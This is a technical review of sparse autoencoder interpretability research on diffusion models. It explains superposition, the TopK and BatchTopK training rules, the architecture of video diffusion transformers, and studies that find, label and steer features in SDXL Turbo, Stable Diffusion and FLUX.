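# Sparse Dictionary Learning on the Activations of Video Diffusion Models

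## What are sparse dictionaries, and what happens inside a video diffusion model?

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods for writing a signal as the sum of a few elements chosen from a large learned set, the dictionary. In the 1990s neuroscientists used it to break up natural images and compared the elements with the responses of cells in the visual cortex. More recently, researchers who study how neural networks work have applied it to activations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes at each layer. A video diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into a short clip, normally to match a written prompt. To train a dictionary on such a model, researchers record its activations while it generates clips and look for recurring parts that a person can recognise, such as an animal, a texture or a camera movement. Most of the published work concerns language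 models and image generators. Video raises further difficulties because time passes within the clip as well as over the steps that remove the noise.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

The simplest way to read an activation is one coordinate, or neuron, at a time. Some neurons have a plain meaning, such as those in certain image classifiers that respond to curves. Many others, called polysemantic, respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection, so any single name for one of them is misleading. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal condition to the definition. Two distinct concepts must each drive the neuron to a large value, and changing that value must affect the model's behaviour on both.

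The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

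When features overlap, activating one makes its neighbours look slightly active too, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. If features are rare, two are seldom active at once, and a nonlinear step can filter out the small false readings. High-dimensional spaces also have far more room than a plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension n, even though only n directions can be mutually perpendicular.

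How far this carries over to large networks is uncertain. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy models, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons also have other possible causes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that perpendicular feature directions will also produce them if the directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. In either case, the meaningful directions don't line up with the neuron axes, so reading the network requires a method for finding them, but superposition changes how many there are to find.

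### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the recorded activations of a larger one, whose own weights stay fixed. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version as an encoder followed by a decoder:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

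The encoder matrix has one row for each feature and scores the activation x against each row. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, leaving a list z of activation values. The decoder matrix has one column for each feature, called its decoder direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its activation value, plus an offset. Both b vectors are learned offsets. Older dictionary methods solved a new optimisation problem for every signal. The encoder replaces that with one quick calculation, which makes the approach workable on billions of activations.

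A dictionary normally has many more features than the activation has coordinates. *D-Scope* (2026), a study of two image diffusion transformers, uses 18,432 features for activations with 1,152 coordinates. In one of its settings, it allows 64 features to be active at once.

Training minimises the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between x and x̂. This loss alone gives no reason to use few features. With more directions than coordinates, many combinations reproduce x exactly, and most of them use a large number of features at once. Something has to enforce sparsity, and the oldest device is the L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the activation values to the loss:

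$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The number λ sets the strength of the L1 penalty. Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but that count changes only in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Halving every activation value and doubling the length of every decoder direction would lower the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, so practitioners fix the length of each direction at one. The penalty also pulls every active value towards zero, even for features that are present, so their values come out too low, an effect called shrinkage.

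Gao and colleagues avoid it with the TopK rule, which keeps the k largest values, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty. This lets one choose the number of active features directly instead of adjusting it indirectly through λ.

In a small example, activations have two coordinates and the dictionary has three unit-length directions, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder scores an activation by its dot product with each direction, with no offsets, and k = 1. The activation x = (3, 4.1) scores 3 on A, 4.1 on B and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4.1 = 5.08 on C, so TopK keeps only C. The reconstruction is 5.08 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.048, 4.064), and the squared error is 0.048² + 0.036² = 0.0036, compared with a squared length of 25.81 for x. The dictionary accounts for x almost entirely with one concept, C, which has no neuron of its own, whereas someone who looked only at the two neurons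 would see both fire and might report concepts A and B together.

An L1 penalty with λ = 1 would also select C here. But shrinkage lowers the value that minimises the total loss to 5.08 − λ/2 = 4.58, which raises the squared error from 0.0036 to about 0.25.

Good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has captured how activations are organised. In the same plane, a dictionary with a direction for every possible angle would reproduce any activation perfectly with one active feature, but it would reveal nothing about that organisation. Gao and colleagues make this point about infinitely wide dictionaries, and they also test theirs in other ways. When they replaced the real activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature dictionary, the model's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing budget, which shows that even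 a very large dictionary leaves out information the network uses.

TopK uses k features for every activation, however much there is to describe. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the limit to the whole batch instead. For a batch of n activations they keep the n × k largest values, so a complicated activation can use more than k features and a simple one fewer. On two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, this gave better reconstructions than TopK at the same average sparsity. The number of active features ranged from one to more than 80, with a cluster of very low counts at the marker that opens a text, where there is little to encode. One would expect a similar spread in images, where a patch of empty sky needs less description than a patch of face. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch limit, so activations can be encoded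 without a batch. It is estimated as the average, across many batches, of the smallest value kept. A related design, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU, but its advantage in preserving the model's predictions was limited to the sparsest setting.

All these versions can waste part of the dictionary on dead features, which stop activating and never recover because inactive features receive little or no training signal. A feature can die if it is poorly initialized, if the sparsity penalty is too strong early in training, or if a few other features have already captured the dominant patterns. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without precautions. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to predict the error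 left by the live ones. With both measures, only 7% of the features in their largest dictionary were dead.

In tests on artificial data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that dead features still become more common in BatchTopK dictionaries when only about 15 features are active on average, even with the auxiliary loss. Many of these features did fire, but too rarely to count as alive. The share of dead features therefore depends on how long a feature must be inactive before it is counted as dead (10 million activations, for Gao and colleagues), so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

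Training produces a set of unlabelled directions, or features. To label a feature, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common, or have a language model do so. A feature that responds to one recognisable concept is called monosemantic. Transcoders use the same basic method, but they predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation.

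### From prompt to clip

Suppose a user wants 81 frames at 480 × 832 pixels from Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a small model in an openly released family of video generators described in *Wan* (2025). First, a text encoder, which is a separate network with fixed weights, turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors. The encoder is not used again after this step.

The model works in a compressed space rather than on pixels, as nearly all large image and video generators do, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026). During training, a variational autoencoder (VAE) shrinks real clips by a factor of eight in height, eight in width and four in time, and stores 16 numbers at each remaining position. The first frame is not compressed in time, so 81 frames become 1 + 80/4 = 21. The result is called the latent video. *CorrFlow* (2026), which builds on this same model, gives its size as 21 latent frames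 of 60 × 104 positions. Generation starts from a block of random noise with the same shape as the latent video.

The denoising network then cuts each latent frame into patches of 2 × 2 positions, giving a 30 × 52 grid of patches. Each patch becomes a token, a vector of 1,536 numbers that passes through 30 transformer blocks. In each block, attention gives every token a weighted mixture of the contents of other tokens, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. After the last block, the network converts the tokens back into the shape of the latent video.

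What the network predicts is a direction of change. In training, Wan's developers take a clean latent video x₁ and a block of noise x₀ and mix them in a random proportion t:

$$x_t = t\,x_1 + (1 - t)\,x_0$$

The network takes the mixture, t and the text as input and is trained to predict the difference x₁ − x₀, which points from the noise to the clip. Generation starts from pure noise at t = 0. At each denoising step, the network predicts this difference and the latent video moves a short way along it. Suppose one number in the latent video starts at −0.5 and the predictions consistently point to a final value of 1.5. The difference is 2, so each of 50 equal steps adds 0.04. Real predictions vary more from step to step. Near the start, the noise is compatible with many clips, and the best guess is roughly their average. Accordingly, researchers who study image generators find that coarse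 layout settles early and fine detail late. Other diffusion models predict the added noise or a related quantity, but use the same loop. After the last step, the VAE's decoder expands the latent video into 81 frames of pixels.

The denoising network comes in two main designs. *oboro* (2025) recounts that until about 2023 it was usually a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its feature maps stage by stage and then enlarges them. The image generators Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL both use one. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022), William Peebles and Saining Xie showed that a plain transformer working on patches of the latent image could replace the U-Net and improved steadily with size. Their diffusion transformer, or DiT, is now the usual choice for video. The change matters in a small way for dictionary research because the grid of positions in their DiT stays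 the same size at every layer, so one position refers to the same patch throughout, while a U-Net's grid shrinks and grows.

Text can enter a diffusion transformer in two ways. With cross-attention, which Wan uses, the video tokens gather information from the text vectors, which never change; *3MDiT* (2025) describes them as read-only. With joint attention, text and video form a single sequence, attend to each other, and both change from block to block. CogVideoX, a video generator built at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI (Yang, Teng and colleagues, *CogVideoX*, 2024), works this way, and it normalises text and video separately because their numerical scales differ. Many image models with joint attention also keep separate weights for text and images. This design is called MMDiT, and *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) discusses it alongside the cross-attention of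 an earlier model, PixArt-α. A researcher can record precisely what the prompt contributes at a given layer of a cross-attention model, whereas joint attention mixes that contribution with everything the video tokens gather from each other.

To make the output follow the prompt more closely, most systems also use classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. The network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the sampler combines them:

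$$u_{\text{guided}} = u_{\text{without}} + w\,(u_{\text{with}} - u_{\text{without}})$$

In the convention used in *On the Design Fundamentals of Diffusion Models* (2023), w = 0 ignores the prompt, w = 1 uses the prompted prediction unchanged, and larger values exaggerate the prompt's effect. If the model predicts 1.0 without the prompt and 1.2 with it, a weight of 5 gives 2.0. Ho and Salimans found that guidance improves sample quality but reduces variety. Guidance also produces two sets of activations at each denoising step, so anyone who trains a dictionary must decide which to record. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) studied Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* and kept only the set computed with the prompt.

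These choices are fairly similar across current video generators. *Moving Alphabet* (2026) adopts what it treats as a standard recipe so that its findings will carry over to deployed systems: joint attention, training on the noise-to-clip difference, compression by a factor of eight in space and four in time, and 2 × 2 patches.

### Frames and denoising steps

Generating a video thus involves two sequences: the frames, in the order they are shown, and the denoising steps that produce them. Each denoising step revises all the frames together, so even the last frame already exists, as noise, at the first step. The literature often calls denoising steps "timesteps", a term that can be mistaken for moments in the video.

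Five indices therefore identify each activation in a video diffusion transformer. Each activation is a vector, which has 1,536 numbers in the small Wan model.

| Index | What it selects | Range for Wan2.1-1.3B, 81 frames at 480 × 832 | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | a transformer block | 30 | layer |
| Denoising step | a pass of the network from noise to clip | chosen by the user; 50 is a common number | none |
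| Frame | a position in the clip's time | 21 latent frames | position in the text |
| Height | a row of patches | 30 | none |
| Width | a column of patches | 52 | none |

In a language model, a layer and a position in the text are enough to identify an activation. In most such models, a word's activation depends only on that word and the ones before it, so it is computed once and doesn't change when later words are added. The tokens of a video model have no such order. Wan's VAE keeps later frames from influencing earlier ones, but the attention in its denoising network runs in both directions, so an activation at the first frame can carry information about the last. CogVideoX uses the same all-to-all attention to handle motion. Earlier models often attended within each frame and then, separately, across frames at a fixed location. In these models, if a person's head moves between two frames,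 the later head has no direct connection to the earlier one, and the information has to travel through background patches.

The denoising steps cause a different kind of problem. Each patch of the clip has an activation at every step, and Yeung and colleagues found in image models that activations at neighbouring steps are so similar that a linear formula predicts much of one from the other, so fifty activations from one patch are far from fifty independent observations. The network also receives the step as an input. In Wan, a small network converts the step into six adjustments, each with one number per channel, that rescale and shift the activations inside each block. A dictionary may therefore represent the same visual content differently at step 5 and step 45 just because the step changed.

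An ordinary SAE also takes in one vector at a time, with no access to the vectors around it. *EraseSAE* (2026) objects that flattening video activations into separate vectors loses their locality in space and time. This loss matters for anything that extends over several patches or frames, as most motion does, but less for everything else, because attention has already mixed information from elsewhere in the clip into each token.

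Despite these complications, such dictionaries could help show whether video generators represent objects, speed or contact internally, which matters to researchers who regard these models as simulators of the world. Yang and colleagues write that video generators "should capture the dynamic nature of the world", and they discarded edited footage from their training data because cuts and effects distort true motion. Watching the output can't show whether such training produces these internal representations. A ball that falls convincingly might reflect a quantity inside the network that tracks its speed, or only a close resemblance to falling balls in the training clips. Barez and colleagues see a role for internal analysis when one already knows that a model produces a behaviour and needs to verify how. If the network does track speed, a feature or small group of features should rise as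 the ball accelerates, do the same for other objects seen from other angles, and alter the fall when someone changes its value during generation.

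## Do sparse autoencoders find interpretable features in image diffusion models?

Sparse autoencoders find features in image generators that people can recognise and use to alter a picture. Most of the evidence comes from three studies. One examined SDXL Turbo, a fast U-Net. Another examined Stable Diffusion 1.5 and an early diffusion transformer. The third examined FLUX.1, a transformer with 12 billion parameters whose joint attention resembles that of many video generators. The results depend on the layer and on whether researchers use a block's full output or only the change it makes to its input.

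### Four blocks of a U-Net

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on SDXL Turbo, a distilled version of the image generator SDXL that needs only one to four denoising steps. They used the one-step setting, where each image gives a single set of activations.

The U-Net contains 11 transformer blocks that use cross-attention to the prompt. Each block takes in the activations at all positions, computes an update T from them and the text c, and adds it to what came in:

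$$D^{\text{out}} = D^{\text{in}} + T(D^{\text{in}}, c)$$

Surkov and colleagues wanted to know what each block does, so they trained on its update alone, since its output also includes what earlier blocks contributed. To choose blocks, they removed one block's update at a time and compared the resulting images by eye for five prompts. Four blocks near the middle of the network mattered most: down.2.1 on the path that shrinks the feature maps, mid.0 at the bottleneck, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 on the path that enlarges them again. SDXL users already knew down.2.1 as the composition block and up.0.1 as the style block.

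The group generated images for 1.5 million captions. The grid at these blocks has 16 × 16 positions, so each block supplied 384 million vectors of 1,280 numbers. The group trained a separate TopK dictionary for each block, usually with 5,120 features, none of which died. The dictionaries in the case studies allow ten active features per position, and those in the editing tests described below allow 160.

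| Block | Apparent role | Explained variance, k = 10 | Change in the image (LPIPS), k = 10 | Specificity of features | Specificity of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | composition | 73.7% | 0.258 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | unclear | 58.8% | 0.163 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | local detail | 64.2% | 0.162 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 | colour, texture, style | 67.1% | 0.145 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

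LPIPS is a distance between images that is meant to match human perception. Here it measures how much the image changes when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the real update. The down.2.1 dictionary explains the most variance, yet its errors change the image most, presumably because a small error in the layout affects everything drawn afterwards. Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to how much reconstruction errors change the image. To keep these errors out of their experiments, Surkov and colleagues added decoder directions to the real update, or subtracted them from it, instead of passing an edited reconstruction back into the network.

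The roles in the table are based largely on case studies. For a prompt about a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue party, the most active down.2.1 features corresponded to the sloth's face, the suit, the people in the background and the string lights. Subtracting one of these features usually removed or changed the matching item. The up.0.0 features corresponded to buttons, collars and an animal's lower jaw, and the up.0.1 features to shadow, lighting and hair texture. Some mid.0 features corresponded to positions, such as the bottom right of a face or the left edge of the main object, and changing them had little visible effect.

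Two experiments support this division. At a strength of −10, changing an up.0.1 feature altered the area where it was active nearly five times as much as the area where it was inactive, compared with 1.3 times for a down.2.1 feature. When the model ran on an empty prompt with a single feature in place of a block's whole update, features from down.2.1 often produced related objects, while those from up.0.1 produced pictures that looked like plain textures.

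### How well the labels fit

The specificity columns show how similar the images that strongly activate a feature are to each other. For each feature, Surkov and colleagues drew ten images at random from the top 5% and averaged their pairwise similarity according to CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space. Unrelated images score 0.57, and images made from the same prompt score 0.89. In down.2.1, features score about 60% of the way from the lower value to the higher one, and single neurons about 25%. The gap is much smaller in mid.0, at roughly 40% and 30%.

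GPT-4o labeled the down.2.1 features after being shown some unrelated images, then images with rising activation, then the strongest examples along with copies that had the inactive regions masked out. Typical labels are "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" and "Yarn and Knitting Textiles". The labels' CLIP similarity to the strongly activating images averaged 0.21, compared with 0.12 for random images and 0.25 for images generated from the labels themselves, which is a practical ceiling.

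The group also tested whether each label predicts when its feature is active, by generating images from the 100 captions closest to the label. The feature was active somewhere in the image 60% of the time, compared with 6% for a random baseline. The misses may come from imprecise labels or from images that didn't follow their prompts. All the label-based figures are for down.2.1, the block whose features are easiest to put into words, because GPT-4o's labels for the other three blocks were too poor to use.

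### Moving features between two images

A feature can match a label without having any influence on the picture. To test for influence, Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench, a benchmark that edits an image while the model is generating it. Each case consists of two runs that start from the same noise, with prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same sentence with a pig. A segmentation model marks the bunny in one image and the pig in the other. The benchmark then scores each feature by its share of the total activation inside each mask:

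$$\gamma = \frac{s_{\text{pig}}}{\sum s_{\text{pig}}} - \frac{s_{\text{bunny}}}{\sum s_{\text{bunny}}}$$

Here, s is the feature's average activation inside the mask, and the sums run over all features. If a snout feature accounts for 5% of the activation in the pig and 1% in the bunny, it scores 0.04. A fur feature that accounts for 6% in each scores zero, so the edit doesn't change it. The model then generates an image from the bunny prompt again, with the highest-scoring features added and the lowest-scoring ones subtracted. A good edit moves the image closer to the pig prompt (measured by CLIP) while changing the original image as little as possible (measured by LPIPS).

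The cases come from PIEBench, an older editing benchmark, and cover nine kinds of edit. The researchers checked the first 50 cases of each kind by hand and kept 296 in all. They compared dictionary features with the blocks' own neurons and with a simple form of activation steering, which transfers the entire update from one mask to the other. For the same amount of change to the original, edits made with the features matched the edit prompt more closely in every category except object deletion, where the deleted object often reappeared elsewhere in the picture.

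The steering baseline was still highly effective. As more features are transferred at normal strength, the edit approaches that baseline, apart from the reconstruction error. The dictionary's advantage is therefore that it can transfer part of the difference between two images instead of all of it. *RIEBench* also needs both images to select features, and *D-Scope* points out that a user with only a text description of the change can't supply them. *RIEBench* is better evidence of what the features do than of how convenient they are for editing.

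The features selected for edits to colour, material, background and style came mostly from up.0.1, and those for the other edits came mostly from up.0.0. The benchmark rarely selected features from mid.0 or down.2.1. The result for down.2.1 surprised the researchers, who had seen its features transform whole pictures. The scoring rule may explain this result. Two runs with the same noise and nearly the same prompt share most of their composition, so composition features are about equally active in both and score near zero.

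### From one denoising step to many

RIEBench used four denoising steps, although its dictionaries were trained only on one-step activations. Surkov and colleagues also applied the dictionaries, without retraining, to the original SDXL, which has different weights and needs at least 20 steps. Explained variance stayed high throughout, and after a short initial phase, the active features at each step closely resembled those at the previous step. Adding a feature still had its expected effect. Interventions that began later preserved more of the original image, and up.0.1 features started to work later than down.2.1 features, consistent with layout tending to settle before texture.

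The group had to change its method for SDXL because the model uses classifier-free guidance. If a feature shifts both the prompted and the unprompted prediction by δ, the guided result moves by only δ. Shifting the prompted prediction alone moves it by wδ, where w is the guidance scale, and shifting the two in opposite directions moves it by (2w − 1)δ. With w = 5, these shifts are δ, 5δ and 9δ. Real networks are not this linear, but the order agrees with the experiments. Adding a tiger-texture feature to both passes had no visible effect even at double strength, and the best results came from adding it to the prompted pass and subtracting it from the unprompted pass.

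Later measurements qualify the claim that one step is enough. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained one dictionary on the updates of the same four blocks over all 50 steps of SDXL. They took the five features most representative of a concept and checked how many stayed the same during denoising. In down.2.1, the average overlap with the first step fell from 0.746 to 0.485, and the other blocks showed the same decline. Neighbouring steps could still be highly similar. If each step permanently replaced only 2% of the features, about 37% of the original set would remain after 49 changes.

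Lei and Yao also measured the older block-by-block dictionaries in their one-step setting and found that 49% of the variance was unexplained on average, compared with the 34% implied by the table above. The prompts and dictionary widths differ, so the figures don't necessarily conflict, but the older dictionaries are less complete than their first results suggest. A one-step dictionary can supply working features for a many-step model, but it can't show which features training on later steps would have added. Other groups therefore include those steps. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) trains separate dictionaries for different steps, SAeUron pools all the steps of one block, and TIDE gives the dictionary the step as an input.

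### What each layer contains

Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Revelio*, asked how specific the visual information is at different depths. They used photographs with known classes instead of generated images, compressed each one, added a chosen amount of noise and passed the result through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt. They then took a layer's full output, including what earlier layers had contributed, and pooled it over all positions into one vector per image. They trained a dictionary with 32 active features on these vectors. Because of the pooling, the features describe an image as a whole and can't be tied to a place in it.

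On Oxford-IIIT Pet, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, bottleneck features grouped animals by pose and position, such as dogs seen from the side. Features from the second upsampling stage, up_ft1, matched single breeds, and those from the next, up_ft2, matched textures such as grass. The layer whose features best matched the classes depended on the dataset. It was the bottleneck for Caltech-101, whose classes include elephants and sailing ships, and for the much larger ImageNet. Coarse shape is often enough to distinguish an elephant from a ship, but not one terrier breed from another.

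Kim and colleagues took the ten images that activated each feature most and computed the standard deviation of their class labels, so a lower score means a purer feature. On the pet images, up_ft1 scored 8.59 and the other layers scored between 9.48 and 9.90. These differences are small, since ten images drawn at random from the dataset's 37 breeds would score about 10. The score also depends on how the breeds are numbered, so a feature that mixes breeds 3 and 4 scores much lower than one that mixes 3 and 30. Because the scores are averages over 1,000 features, some individual features can still be very pure, and the published examples include features whose top images nearly all show one breed. The gap between layers was much wider on Caltech-101, where the bottleneck scored 9.35 and up_ft1 scored 21.33.

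The classification tests are stronger evidence for the pet images. Kim and colleagues trained a small convolutional classifier on the same layers, with these results for pet breeds:

| Model | Layer | Accuracy at noise level 25 | Accuracy at noise level 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | bottleneck | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | up_ft1 | 88.6% | 86.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | bottleneck | 56.8% | 56.2% |
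| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | up_ft1 | 84.7% | 81.8% |
| DiT | block 10 | 87.5% | 80.9% |
| DiT | block 14 | 88.6% | 83.0% |

Noise level 0 is a clean image and 1,000 is pure noise. Breeds were easiest to classify at low noise levels, while Caltech-101 classes were easier to classify at an intermediate level. This fits the order in which image content becomes fixed during generation.

The classifier uses the layer's dense activations rather than the dictionary, so its results show that breed information is present in up_ft1, but not that the sparse features contain it. The two tests also disagree on Caltech-101, where features were much purer at the bottleneck but the classifier still did slightly better with up_ft1. This is possible because a layer can hold plenty of class information without having separate features for the classes.

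In the transformer, block 14, near the middle, produced more class-specific features than earlier or later blocks. Kim and colleagues did not find the pose and composition features they had seen in the U-Net. When they coloured each position by its principal components, the U-Net's maps separated objects clearly, while the transformer's maps were blurred. They suggest that convolution favours spatial structure and that attention spreads information across the whole image.

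### Scaling up to FLUX

FLUX.1 is far larger than these models. According to *DifFRACT* (2026), it has 19 double-stream blocks, which keep separate weights for text and image tokens, and 38 single-stream blocks. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025), Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues studied FLUX.1 schnell, a variant that can generate an image in one step. They focused on the residual stream at layer 18 of the double-stream blocks, about halfway through the model's parameters. The residual stream is the running total to which every block adds its update.

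The first dictionaries explained more than 60% of the variance, but over 99% of their features were dead, whether or not training included the auxiliary loss meant to prevent this. Fewer than 1,000 features survived. This happened because the variance of the activations is concentrated in a few dozen directions, to a degree that would be unusual in a text model. If an activation has two independent components with variances of 100 and 1, for example, a dictionary that reproduces only the first explains 99% of the variance, and training puts almost no pressure on it to learn more.

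Shabalin and colleagues addressed this by whitening the activations, which means rotating them onto their principal components, centring each component and dividing it by its standard deviation. In the example above, ignoring the second component would now leave half the variance unexplained. The share of dead features fell below 30%. Centring and rescaling without the rotation worked about as well, so the essential part is giving the small components equal weight. It is still unclear what the dominant directions represent, though the group suggests they may encode position, noise or an image embedding.

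The main dictionary has 64,000 features, about 21 for every coordinate of the activation, with 64 active at a time. The researchers scored the features using two instances of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The first received images with the active regions painted blue and described what they had in common. The second received single images and rated the description from 0 to 1. Dictionary features generally scored higher than the model's own neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely well. The researchers published the scores as distributions, without averages. The test used only the images that activate a feature most, so it gives little evidence about weaker activations, and the researchers warn that it may favour simple properties such as colour.

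They also compared the sparse autoencoder with Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA), which builds its dictionary from real activations instead of learning directions. ITDA goes through the data and adds an activation whenever the existing dictionary reconstructs it badly. For each new input, an optimisation procedure finds a sparse combination of dictionary elements, so no encoder is trained. The dictionary takes minutes to build, and each element can be traced to one patch of one image. At similar dictionary sizes, ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than the sparse autoencoder, and its interpretation scores were about the same.

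Although the two methods' scores were tied, visual inspection showed that ITDA elements tended to represent colours, textures and regions, while the autoencoder's features more often represented objects such as hats and faces and covered them more completely. The scores don't reflect this difference because an accurate description of a colour scores as high as an accurate description of a hat. The autoencoder is therefore more useful for finding or altering objects than its score suggests.

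Shabalin and colleagues steered image generation by adding a feature's decoder direction to the layer 18 activations for a rectangular area of the image. The result often matched the examples that activated the feature most strongly, but only if the prompt was already related to the feature. An anime feature changed the picture for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Steering at all seven denoising steps left visible artefacts, so they stopped after the fifth. Subtracting a feature removed only small details.

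Most of the engineering went into fitting the model and the training on one machine. FLUX and its text encoder take up 48 GB at 16-bit precision, and the group used Google TPUs with 128 GB in total. They stored the weights in four bits, split them across the chips and never unpacked a full weight matrix in memory. A batched decoder computed reconstructions without storing every feature's score. They describe this decoder and a more efficient way of collecting the model's activations as the most important improvements, but don't report an overall speed-up. They also saved computation by using 256 × 256 pixel images generated in one step and training on 30 million tokens, less than a tenth of the number used to train each SDXL Turbo dictionary.

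### Updates, full activations and the two architectures

U-Nets and transformers both add each block's update to a running total, so in either architecture a dictionary can be trained on the updates or on the total itself, the full activation. Suppose the activation entering a block is (20, 3) and the block adds (0.5, 1). A dictionary trained on updates receives (0.5, 1), where the second number is larger. A dictionary trained on full activations receives (20.5, 4), where the first number is much larger even though the block barely changed it. The update shows what a block contributes but omits any concept that an earlier block established and this block didn't change. The full activation includes that concept, which later blocks can use, but doesn't show which block it came from.

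This choice affects which directions the autoencoder learns, but not how a researcher adds them to the model. A block's output is its input plus its update, so adding a decoder direction to the update is the same as adding it to the output.

Full activations are harder to train on than updates. This is true of FLUX and of one of the two other transformers that *D-Scope* examined, where a dictionary explained 99.97% of the variance while using 1.5% of its features. Subtracting the average activation first generally brought more features into use. Surkov and colleagues trained on plain updates in SDXL Turbo and had no dead features. Explained variance is also not directly comparable between the two settings. A dictionary of full activations can score highly by reproducing a few large directions that may have little to do with the picture, so 74% for an update can be more informative than a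 higher figure for full activations.

The healthier dictionaries could be due to training on updates or to the change in architecture. FLUX allows a closer comparison because Surkov and colleagues also trained a dictionary on that model, using the updates of layer 18. They chose this layer because its activations were unusually large and removing or altering it had a strong effect. Their dictionary has 12,288 features, with 20 active at a time, and was trained on about 410 million updates. Its features changed images from the one-step model, the same model at four steps and the related FLUX.1 dev at 25 steps. For good results, though, they added each feature at layer 18 and every later layer, a stronger intervention than Shabalin and colleagues used. The two dictionaries also differ in size, sparsity and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on updates.

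In both architectures, dictionary features are easier to interpret than neurons, they respond to recognisable parts of an image, and adding them changes the output. Dictionaries trained on one denoising step also work at later steps in both. As in language models, the number of active features varies with the content. *PEAK* (2026), which used BatchTopK dictionaries to erase concepts, found that patches with detailed content activated more features than background patches.

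The specialization of blocks is less certain to carry over to video transformers. In U-Nets, Surkov et al. and Kim et al. both found coarse structure near the bottleneck and texture further along the upsampling path. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) still relies on those results and trains on the same four blocks of SDXL Turbo. A transformer has no bottleneck and many more blocks of equal shape, and the detailed work on FLUX covers only one layer. The middle of the network is a reasonable place to start in a video transformer, but there is no basis yet for expecting separate blocks for composition and style.

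Transformers can have local features. The FLUX dictionaries, trained on individual patches, contain features that are active on a hat or a face and inactive in the rest of the picture. The blurred maps from the early diffusion transformer don't contradict this, because Kim and colleagues pooled activations across positions before training their dictionaries, which therefore couldn't have found features tied to a location.

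## How can one dictionary follow features across denoising steps?

A diffusion model runs the same network at every denoising step, and the network's activations move from coarse layout to fine detail. Following a feature across steps requires that it keep its identity, so that feature 412 is the same at step 5 and at step 45, and that we can tell when it acts. Researchers have tried four designs: a separate dictionary for each step, one dictionary for all steps, one whose encoder also receives the step as input, and one that treats a whole denoising trajectory as a single training example. The evidence here on all four comes from image generators.

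### A separate dictionary for each step

Tinaz and colleagues trained separate dictionaries for the first, middle and last of 50 denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a U-Net. They did this for the bottleneck and the nearest blocks on the downsampling and upsampling paths. Each TopK dictionary has 5,120 features and was trained on one block's updates for 200,000 prompts. With 20 active features, the bottleneck dictionary explained 63% of the variance at the first step and 57% at the middle and last steps.

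To label features without a language model, the group generated images for 40,000 new prompts and outlined the objects in them using tagging, detection and segmentation models. A feature received an object's name if the area where it was active and the object's outlined area had an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5, meaning that the two areas shared more than half of the total area they covered together.

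With these labels, the group could predict where an object would appear before the image had formed. At each position, they took the most active features and converted their names into word vectors. Positions whose vectors were close to the one for "church", for example, formed the predicted region for the church. They compared these predictions with the finished images for 5,000 prompts. At the first step, when the network's own estimate of the final image shows nothing recognisable, the bottleneck predictions had an average IoU of about 0.26. Two regions of equal size with that score share about 41% of their area, so the predictions give an object's rough location but not its shape. Some of the overlap may also arise because main objects tend to sit near the centre.

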